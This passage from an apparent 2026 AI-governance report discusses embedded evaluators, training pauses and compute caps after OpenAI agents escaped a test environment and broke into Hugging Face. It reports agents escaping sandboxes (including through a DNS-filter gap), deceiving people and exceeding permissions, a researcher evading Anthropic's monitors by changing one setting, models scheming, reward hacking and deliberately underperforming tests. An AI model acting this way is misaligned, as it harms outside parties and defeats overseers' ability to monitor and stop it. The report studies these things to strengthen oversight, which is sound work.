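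Product rules would not have applied, because the dangerous version of the models existed only inside OpenAI. After the attack, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, and found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. An inspector who examined what OpenAI sells might therefore have felt reassured.

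Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as what its monitors cover and how staff respond to alarms. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it is now piloting the alternative it recommends, evaluators who work inside OpenAI. The argument is still hard to answer for the main model, because OpenAI didn't plan to release it and there would have been no pre-release test.

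METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and reported on 26 June that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, according to Bright Defense's *OpenAI's Rogue AI Attacks Hugging Face*. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* argues that the attack required no more hacking ability than Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 were already known to have. Outsiders therefore had evidence before the attack that both models could hack and that Sol cheated, but they didn't know that OpenAI's agents had already found a way out of their test environment.

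Disclosure could have given them that information, but only under a rule that covered near misses. OpenAI's staff discovered the takeover of the package service on 5 July. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have given a regulator a report by 8 July, three days before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. If the rule had also covered the alarm of 27 June, the report would have arrived by 30 June. The regulator would still have needed to understand the report and act on it within days. Congress may not choose such a rule. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on 23 July and which cites the break-in as an example. The Act's reporting duty covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

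Inspectors inside the company would have had the best chance of detecting the problem in time. From May onwards they could have seen the notes, the alarms and the decision to let the test continue. However, OpenAI's own staff had access to all of this and did not understand what it meant. METR's team needed six days and extensive help from AI to analyse about a week of activity, even though they already knew what had happened. Inspectors are therefore unlikely to catch the next attack by reading transcripts. They could more usefully check which tests the company monitors automatically and who has the authority to stop one. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Although this is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, it suggests that the most important gap was the lack of such monitoring, which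 an inspector could have found by asking.

Some security specialists see little in the incident that calls for new kinds of oversight. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends the familiar precautions of isolating systems that run untrusted code and monitoring credentials. An expert quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* calls the talk of rogue AI overblown, although he considers the speed of the attack a massive shift.

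They are probably right about this attack. The agents could not have reached Hugging Face if OpenAI's test machines had had no route to the internet, even through another internal service. OpenAI has since removed the package service from that environment, and has also paused some of its model work. But patching known flaws was not enough, because the agents got out again within two days of the repair through a flaw nobody had known about. Stronger isolation also makes research slower and less convenient, and OpenAI had decided before July that some of its tests needed a connection to outside software.

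Better security still needs outside inspection, because somebody has to check that it is in place. The staff who handled the June alarm knew about the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance when OpenAI repaired the service in July. An inspector with access to both groups could have asked them about the message board before the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

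## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside an AI company with about as much access as an employee. No law requires developers to admit embedded evaluators, but Anthropic promised in September 2026 to do so. OpenAI made a similar promise, and by mid-October a team from METR had started work at Anthropic.

### How an embedded evaluation works

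Charnock, Williams and colleagues wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The paper gives a detailed plan built around seven questions that a company and its evaluators have to settle before work begins.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of AI agents, security controls, alignment, other areas | At least the first three |
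| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, permanently | Permanently |
| When do assessments happen? | When the company chooses, on a schedule, after set events, unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
| On what terms? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | All agreed in advance |
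| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | The senior employee, then the board; later, a government body too |

The company vets the evaluators, and it can give them company laptops, log what they open and restrict what they take off the premises. Within those limits, the evaluators should see whatever the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see. (Alignment researchers try to make models do what their developers intend.) If the company refuses a request for more access, it should tell the evaluators why.

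Evaluators need several kinds of evidence because a company's own figures can be accurate but misleading. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1 percent of traffic escaped its monitoring, but the monitors that read agents' written reasoning did not run on the hacking tests behind the July break-in. To check a figure like this, an evaluator can run a test agent through the live monitoring system, ask the engineers which activity is exempt, and read the incident log to see what the monitors missed.

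Evaluators can also test security controls directly by telling a capable model to try to escape from its test environment, seeing whether it succeeds, and timing how long the company takes to notice.

Before publishing, the evaluators show the company a draft. The company can correct errors and remove sensitive details, but should not be able to remove a finding because it is embarrassing. The evaluators tell readers whether the removals affect their conclusions. The company then publishes a response stating which recommendations it will adopt and by when.

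A named senior employee is accountable for that response. If this person does too little about a serious problem, the evaluators can go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues would eventually let evaluators go to a government body too, but they expect this to be difficult while companies can decline to host them.

### Promises and first steps

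*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a three-step plan to slow AI development so that safety work can keep up. The first step is to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step whatever its competitors did, and asked governments to require competitors to do the same. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei considers them essential because outsiders could not otherwise verify a promise to slow down.

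According to Charnock and colleagues, Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to employee-like access for independent evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Only Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement. OpenAI had already hosted METR and Redwood Research over the summer.

At the end of September, Anthropic and other companies made a related pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that delayed bringing in evaluators would face no legal penalty. The pledge to "partner" also does not specify how much access evaluators would get. A few days of testing through an outside interface might satisfy it, and leading developers already offered that.

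Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. On 18 September it announced an agreement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR's team employee-like access. It is also working with SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

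According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), METR's team at Anthropic has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. METR has much less freedom in its ordinary tests. When it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's September release, it had access through an interface for 10 business days, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before both sides approved the final text (METR, 2026).

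### What METR learned from deeper access

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to those models, shared non-public information about how their staff used them, and answered a detailed questionnaire about capabilities and monitoring.

METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from a company actively investigating, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

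The finding about motive came largely from incidents involving hard tasks, in which agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. The July break-in closely fits this description.

The strongest evidence for embedding evaluators in companies came from a smaller exercise within the same project. In March, one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving agent and trying to get past the company's monitors. The researcher disabled or evaded them with modest effort. For example, changing one setting made an agent's activity appear to come from a different tool, and the monitors ignored it. METR described some of the weaknesses as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge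 of Anthropic's systems. A tester who could only send questions to a model would have had little chance of finding them.

METR also concluded that, because current models do their hardest thinking in writing, they would find it very hard to disable the monitors. Had Anthropic been monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming, these would have revealed the plan almost immediately. In a separate METR experiment, monitors caught an average of 52 percent of misbehaviour without access to a model's reasoning and 80 percent with it.

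That reassurance is already weaker than it was in May, because an assessment that depends on how models think can go out of date with the next model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes when it does reason.

The March exercise was also narrow. METR's account of it mentions no test of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. OpenAI's response to its own alarm in June showed that this step can fail too.

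METR returned to Anthropic between August and October to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the project, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing staff surveys and internal data on computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it was not fully embedded.

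During the same project, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic, its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted the company's view that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Such disagreement is useful to a regulator because a company that sets its own threshold normally also decides whether it has crossed it.

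### Short visits and permanent presence

The March exercise and the summer investigation at OpenAI were both visits. Companies find visits easier to accept because they know how much staff time a visit will take, but a visit can end before the evaluators have finished. At OpenAI, the planned two days grew to six only because the company agreed to the extra time.

The timing of a visit can also distort what evaluators see. A company that chooses the date may pick a time when it expects good results. With a fixed schedule, staff can tidy their records beforehand. If an event such as a large jump in a model's abilities triggers a visit, evaluators may still have to rely on the company to report it. Unannounced visits avoid much of this, and inspectors already use them in food hygiene and nuclear safeguards. But an AI company needs time to vet evaluators and arrange secure access.

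Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to stay at AI companies, and they point to industries where inspectors already work on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the federal bank regulator keeps a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Resident evaluators can learn how a company works, check whether a fix still works a month later, and start investigating an incident without negotiating a new contract.

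The speed of AI development is a good reason to accept the extra cost. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete grows by about 60% between quarterly reports.

Working alongside a company's staff can make evaluators less willing to criticise them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, or having their findings reviewed by colleagues who do not work at the company. With rotation, each new evaluator would need time to learn the company's systems, so review by colleagues seems the better choice while experienced evaluators are scarce.

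### Examining the training run itself

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to carry out "training-run assessments", which examine how a company trained a model. Evaluators would look at saved checkpoints, the tasks the model practised on, the behaviour that training rewarded, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. It argues that testing the finished model will not be enough to detect this.

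Checkpoints let evaluators examine how a model changed during training. Suppose a model's tendency to deceive rises for two weeks of training and then drops suddenly. The developer may have fixed the problem, or the model may have learned to hide it. A tester who sees only the final version would find little deception in either case. An evaluator with the earlier checkpoints could see when the change happened and ask what the developer did that week.

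An experiment at Anthropic supports Apollo's concern. Charnock and colleagues describe a model, nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", that sought rewards instead of doing its tasks as intended. It showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment. The experiment shows that a standard set of tests can miss such a model, though one example can't establish how often ordinary training produces them.

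Developers guard their training methods closely, so Apollo's proposal depends on how much evaluators need to see. A random sample may be enough for common faults. If 1 percent of a model's training tasks reward cheating, the chance that a sample of 300 tasks contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent.

If only one task in 10,000 rewards cheating, the chance that the sample includes such a task falls to about 3 percent. Sampling can therefore reveal a careless training process, but it will usually miss a single bad task. The evaluator also has to recognise the fault when they see it.

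Apollo suggests starting with tests that evaluators write and the developer runs on its own checkpoints while training continues. This would not delay a release. The developer could still run the tests incorrectly or leave out bad results, so outsiders would eventually need to inspect the process directly.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of audit by how much the auditor must take on trust. An evaluator who tests a live monitor has to trust the company less than one who reads a report about it. But even evaluators working inside a company may have incomplete records. In the Hugging Face investigation, about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, apparently for ordinary technical reasons such as systems resetting. The highest level of audit requires ruling out deliberate deception by the company, and for that evaluators would need records that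 the company could not alter.

### Independence and money

A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave. The investigators' worry about future invitations had already affected parts of their report on the July break-in. An evaluator who depended on the company for income would have even more reason to be careful.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter about this in September. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

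- Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them disclose where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board.
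- Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding continues even when they report bad news.
- Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees, except to customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

The letter does not forbid companies to pay their evaluators, but METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its assessments. Companies do give it free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. A company that withdrew this access would make some of METR's work harder but would not reduce its staff's pay.

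Accenture is in a weaker position. Anthropic will pay it, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. If much of that work involves Anthropic's models, the arrangement would be hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on other business. A consulting firm that reported a serious fault in a model might have to explain to its other clients why it had recommended that model.

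The common industry fund in Anthropic's June proposal is the best available remedy for the payment problem, but it would not help if a company could still refuse to let evaluators in.

### Secrets inside the company and outside it

An evaluator working inside an AI company may overhear how it trains its models, which would be valuable information to competitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions from other fields. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms and have read-only access to a bank's systems. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. An AI evaluator could face a similar wait before joining a competitor. In that respect, the evaluator would pose less risk than the company's own employees, who may be able to move directly to a rival.

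Testing a model on site can also be more secure than testing it remotely. A remote tester needs login credentials that work over the internet, and a thief who stole them might be able to copy the model's weights or remove its safeguards. This weakens the security case for companies to refuse embedded evaluators.

Evaluators may also learn a great deal that they cannot publish. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's October assessment. It could probably have justified those redactions under either of the newer promises, since Amodei's terms allow Anthropic to remove commercially sensitive information and the open letter allows removals that protect intellectual property.

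Those removals mattered more because the evidence was hard to interpret. According to METR, much of it had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have read it differently, but they did not have the full version. A regulator could reduce this problem by receiving that version in confidence, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for the most serious cases.

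Companies also worry about legal liability. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report that its security consultant had prepared. An embedded evaluator's notes could end up in court the same way. While hosting evaluators is voluntary, only the companies that admit them take this risk. This puts the most careful companies at a disadvantage, which is a strong argument for requiring all large developers to host evaluators.

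### Too few people and no power to stop anything

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessment of frontier models as still fairly new. It argues that outsiders can add to a company's safety work but not replace it, because the company's staff know its systems best. But OpenAI's own staff misjudged the June alarm. Outsiders might have misjudged it too, but they would have had less reason to hope the test could continue.

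Qualified outsiders are hard to find. If five developers each hosted a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 30 evaluators between them, nearly as many as the EU's whole model-evaluation unit had when enforcement began. They would need more if each developer admitted several organisations. Moving people into this work might also leave gaps elsewhere, such as in testing before release.

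The Accenture agreement could increase the number of evaluators. It is worth a billion dollars over five years, or $200 million a year, which is twice what the June House draft proposed for CAISI. Accenture expects to invest at least the same amount. But the money will first expand a firm that Anthropic pays, and governments and independent groups will have to recruit from the same small pool of people, probably at lower salaries.

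Embedded evaluators also cannot force a company to act. This matters little when a problem is cheap to fix. In March, METR found that Anthropic's monitors ignored subagents, the helpers an AI agent starts to do part of its work, and the company fixed the fault in less than 24 hours. Stopping a training run would cost far more, and a company could reasonably dispute whether the evidence justified it. METR had doubts about the early-warning threshold, but Anthropic was not obliged to change its assessment in response.

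Inspectors in other industries have legal backing. An American slaughterhouse, for example, may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. But Anthropic could legally continue training if METR's team left.

An evaluator's critical report could still alert a state attorney general, persuade a customer to leave, or give a regulator grounds to investigate. Under Anthropic's June proposal, an agency or a court could act on such a report directly. California may yet require embedded auditors, unless Congress prevents it.

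The European Commission already has much of the power that these evaluators lack, but it can inspect models only for particular investigations, and it is uncertain whether its authority covers models that a company does not release. A permanent team of evaluators could monitor those models every day, but would still need to report problems to someone with legal authority.

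## Limits on training itself

Embedded evaluators can tell a company to stop a training run, but the company decides whether to do so. OpenAI has paused some of its own training twice since the July break-in. Other proposals would give that decision to a government agency or cap training worldwide by treaty.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Smaller runs continued, but its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the break-in, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at that level needs adequate safeguards during development, even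 if the company never plans to release it. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement.

OpenAI also introduced a rule for stopping risky activity. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored models use to generate output, extra computing that a less careful competitor could avoid.

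A month later OpenAI had to use its new procedures. On 20 September an agent practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. That was much slower than the August rule allowed, unless the alert was below the highest priority.

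OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case relied on two assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any successful attempt. Only the second proved correct. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

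OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that now lets staff halt a model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to. It cuts off the model centrally, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no off switch. But it doesn't speed up the decision itself, and indecision may have accounted for much of the September delay.

### Reviews between stages

In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards.

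During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Research can also involve much larger groups of agents than customers use. OpenAI's example is the 10,000 agents it combined to solve the Navier–Stokes math problem. Internal deployment takes the model out of isolation and gives it access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before that, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and how easily people can monitor it. Before a public release, it runs more safety tests and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

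The review before internal deployment fills a gap in most of the laws and bills, which focus far more on release. But OpenAI conducts the review itself, and no outsider has to agree to the outcome. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which is a full, evidence-based argument about the risk, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. Legislators could make this a permission rule by requiring an outside body to accept the documentation before the run continues.

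### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Many developers have promised to stop under certain conditions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the company has suitable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

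According to The Next Web's report on the signatories, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly because of this decision. The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) takes the stricter view that a company on track to destroy the world should use any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do.

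Anthropic's argument is reasonable if a pause would only move the work to a worse company. It is weaker if the danger comes from Anthropic's own model, as the danger in July came from OpenAI's own agents, because stopping that model removes a danger that competitors' models don't replace. Anthropic could also have kept a promise to pause whenever its main competitors did. Each company might then wait for the others to pause first, which is a good reason to make pausing a legal obligation.

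On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Amodei says no incident prompted the training delay, and he describes the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

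Anthropic is therefore slowing down without promising to do so again. Under SB 53, California could sue it for breaking a promise in its safety framework, but not for ending an experiment early.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law with two limits on development. The first is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement. Amodei thinks this is not yet possible but may be soon. A developer that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

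Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which still lets staff use the new model for safety and security work.

A 90-day wait would usually delay the next model by less than 90 days, because the company could keep using its previous model in the meantime. Suppose research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, and the wait lasts w days. In that time the old model does work that would have taken the new one w/s days, so the delay is

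w × (1 − 1/s) days.

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait delays research by 45 days. The delay is about 8 days if the model speeds up research by only 10 percent, and 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast. These figures assume the next model takes more than 90 days to build. The rule therefore slows developers most when AI is speeding up research most, which is an advantage.

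The speed limit also addresses some sceptics' doubts. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American in June that he saw no real cause for concern about self-improvement and expected AI simply to keep progressing. If he is right, s will stay close to 1 and the limit will barely constrain developers.

Häggström thinks the limit is far too weak. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by at most 84 days, and only if no progress happened during them. If each new model doubled the speed of research and the company kept using the old one during each wait, the delay would be only 42 days.

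Amodei calls his principles an early outline. A law would have to define "significantly greater capabilities", or a developer could release a series of small improvements that never triggered a wait. It would also have to specify when the wait begins, since developers often keep training a model after its release. Finally, it would have to distinguish safety research from capability research. The two can overlap, because a model that searches training software for security flaws will also find ordinary bugs, and fixing those can make the next model better. Embedded evaluators could check which model did which work, but they would still have to decide whether the work counted as safety or capability research.

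### Capability thresholds

Amodei's other limit is broader. In September he suggested that governments could pace development either by restricting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, or by blocking models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He now prefers the second method, according to Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, because it rewards companies for making models safer instead of only slowing them down.

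Under Amodei's proposal, government agencies or licensed private firms would test models for biological, hacking, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could then block a release or an internal training run, a power Parekh describes as close to a licence to train. It could act earlier than under the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency orders could stop a run only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

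Inspectors can check computing power against chip logs, but nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. An agency would have to either rely on forecasts from earlier models or test checkpoints during training and order the developer to stop partway through. A law would also have to specify which score counts as dangerous and what safeguards are sufficient at that score. A model that deliberately does poorly on the tests could stay below the threshold, though the agency could make this harder by testing several checkpoints in different ways.

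On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers would raise only as they proved that their safeguards work. Parekh points out that they propose no waiting period, government role or enforcement. The companies would therefore decide for themselves whether the proof was sufficient.

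### A treaty to cap training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose going much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute is a non-profit that regards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) as a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers could build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition and govern it through an Executive Council.

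The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require the coalition's approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would require neither. The example run, at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is 46 times the size of the largest permitted run, and its 20,000 chips would reach the limit in about 35 hours. Many existing models also used more compute in training than the limit would allow, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit would apply only to new training, so people could keep using existing models.

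To enforce the cap, the coalition would locate existing AI chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections. It would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might show whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

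The 16-chip limit fits the ban well. An H100 is about as fast as the chips in the example run, so 16 of them at 40 percent of peak speed would take about five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP. But they could reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about 18 days, so a hidden cluster of this size could evade monitoring while staying far below the ban's threshold.

Better algorithms could still make small runs dangerous, so the treaty would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. The research ban is the treaty's weakest part, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily tell what a small group of researchers has discovered. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would have been technically workable if governments had adopted it in 2025, but warn that new methods could undermine it.

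They acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. The world would give up some beneficial AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections could leak sensitive information. The treaty would also create some openings for authoritarian power, though they think the current path creates more. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

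### Irreversible harm and the use of extra time

The case for such a drastic treaty rests on the risk of irreversible harm. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, since governments already demand strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. But the 10 percent figure comes from expert opinion, not a measured failure rate. Amodei believes careful choices can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz objects that Amodei mostly asserts this. With so little evidence either way, a limit that officials can tighten or relax is easier to justify than a ban that might last for decades.

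A slowdown also has to produce something useful. Amodei thinks it would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. Current models can deceive people and carry out attacks, so researchers can learn from them. He estimates that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His own speed limit would add only 45 days per generation, so gaining a year would take about eight generations. Most of the extra time would have to come from the capability thresholds or from longer waits.

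### Rivals who do not join

The most common objection to any limit is that a competitor will ignore it. Amodei himself rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Anthropic's six-week delay is nearly a quarter of that time.

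Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as export controls on chips, and that the US lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. This argument works for a single delay or a short wait, but repeated delays would eventually use up the lead. Long-term limits need China's participation, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the next competitor would undermine even a US–Chinese agreement within a couple of years unless it covered other countries.

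Domestic competitors are easier to bind than foreign ones. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman raised the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies at an OpenAI staff meeting, though consensus might be hard to reach. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination face legal obstacles and would need government support. A law that applied to every frontier developer would remove most of this coordination problem within the United States.

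International cooperation has barely begun. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

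### Lost benefits, power and verification

Delaying new models can also cause deaths by delaying cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a pause of several years could lead to many deaths. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lead to far fewer, and companies could keep using existing models for medical research in the meantime. The treaty would also leave existing models in use, but it could delay better ones for decades, so its supporters need much stronger evidence of danger.

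Critics also fear that limits will concentrate power in a few companies. Amodei replied in August that this depends on the regulation, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). Exemptions for small companies help, but they don't limit the power of the officials who decide which training runs may continue. Under the treaty, the United States and China would hold much of that power worldwide. Courts could restrain an American agency, but there is no comparable check on the two governments acting together.

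Limits are useful only if somebody can check them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's call for a coordinated slowdown as a proposal for AI arms control. Large training runs are easier to find than many weapons programmes because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A 14-day or 90-day wait is harder to verify, since a developer could break it without buying any chips. Checking it would require access to the company's internal records, which embedded evaluators might have but a foreign government would not.

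## One training run under each set of rules

The example run of 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP falls under some of these rules and outside others. To compare the rules by date, suppose the developer reserves its chips on 15 November 2027 and starts pre-training on 1 January 2028. By then the EU's rules for hiring tools and all three state laws will apply, unless lawmakers change them. Pre-training ends on 21 February and reinforcement learning ends at the end of March. From April to July only the developer's staff use the model. On 1 August the developer releases it in a chatbot and sells access to a recruitment company, which starts selling a hiring tool in Europe in December.

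This developer earns $2 billion a year, spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, sells in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. It has never trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Suppose also that Congress has enacted Anthropic's June 2026 proposal and that the developer hosts a permanent team of embedded evaluators.

### From the chip order to the end of training

The EU's rules apply first. The developer knows in November that the run will exceed 10^25 FLOP, so it has until 29 November to notify the Commission. Under the Code, it then has four weeks, until 27 December at the latest, to settle its safety framework. During training, staff run the Code's lighter tests at the points set out in the framework.

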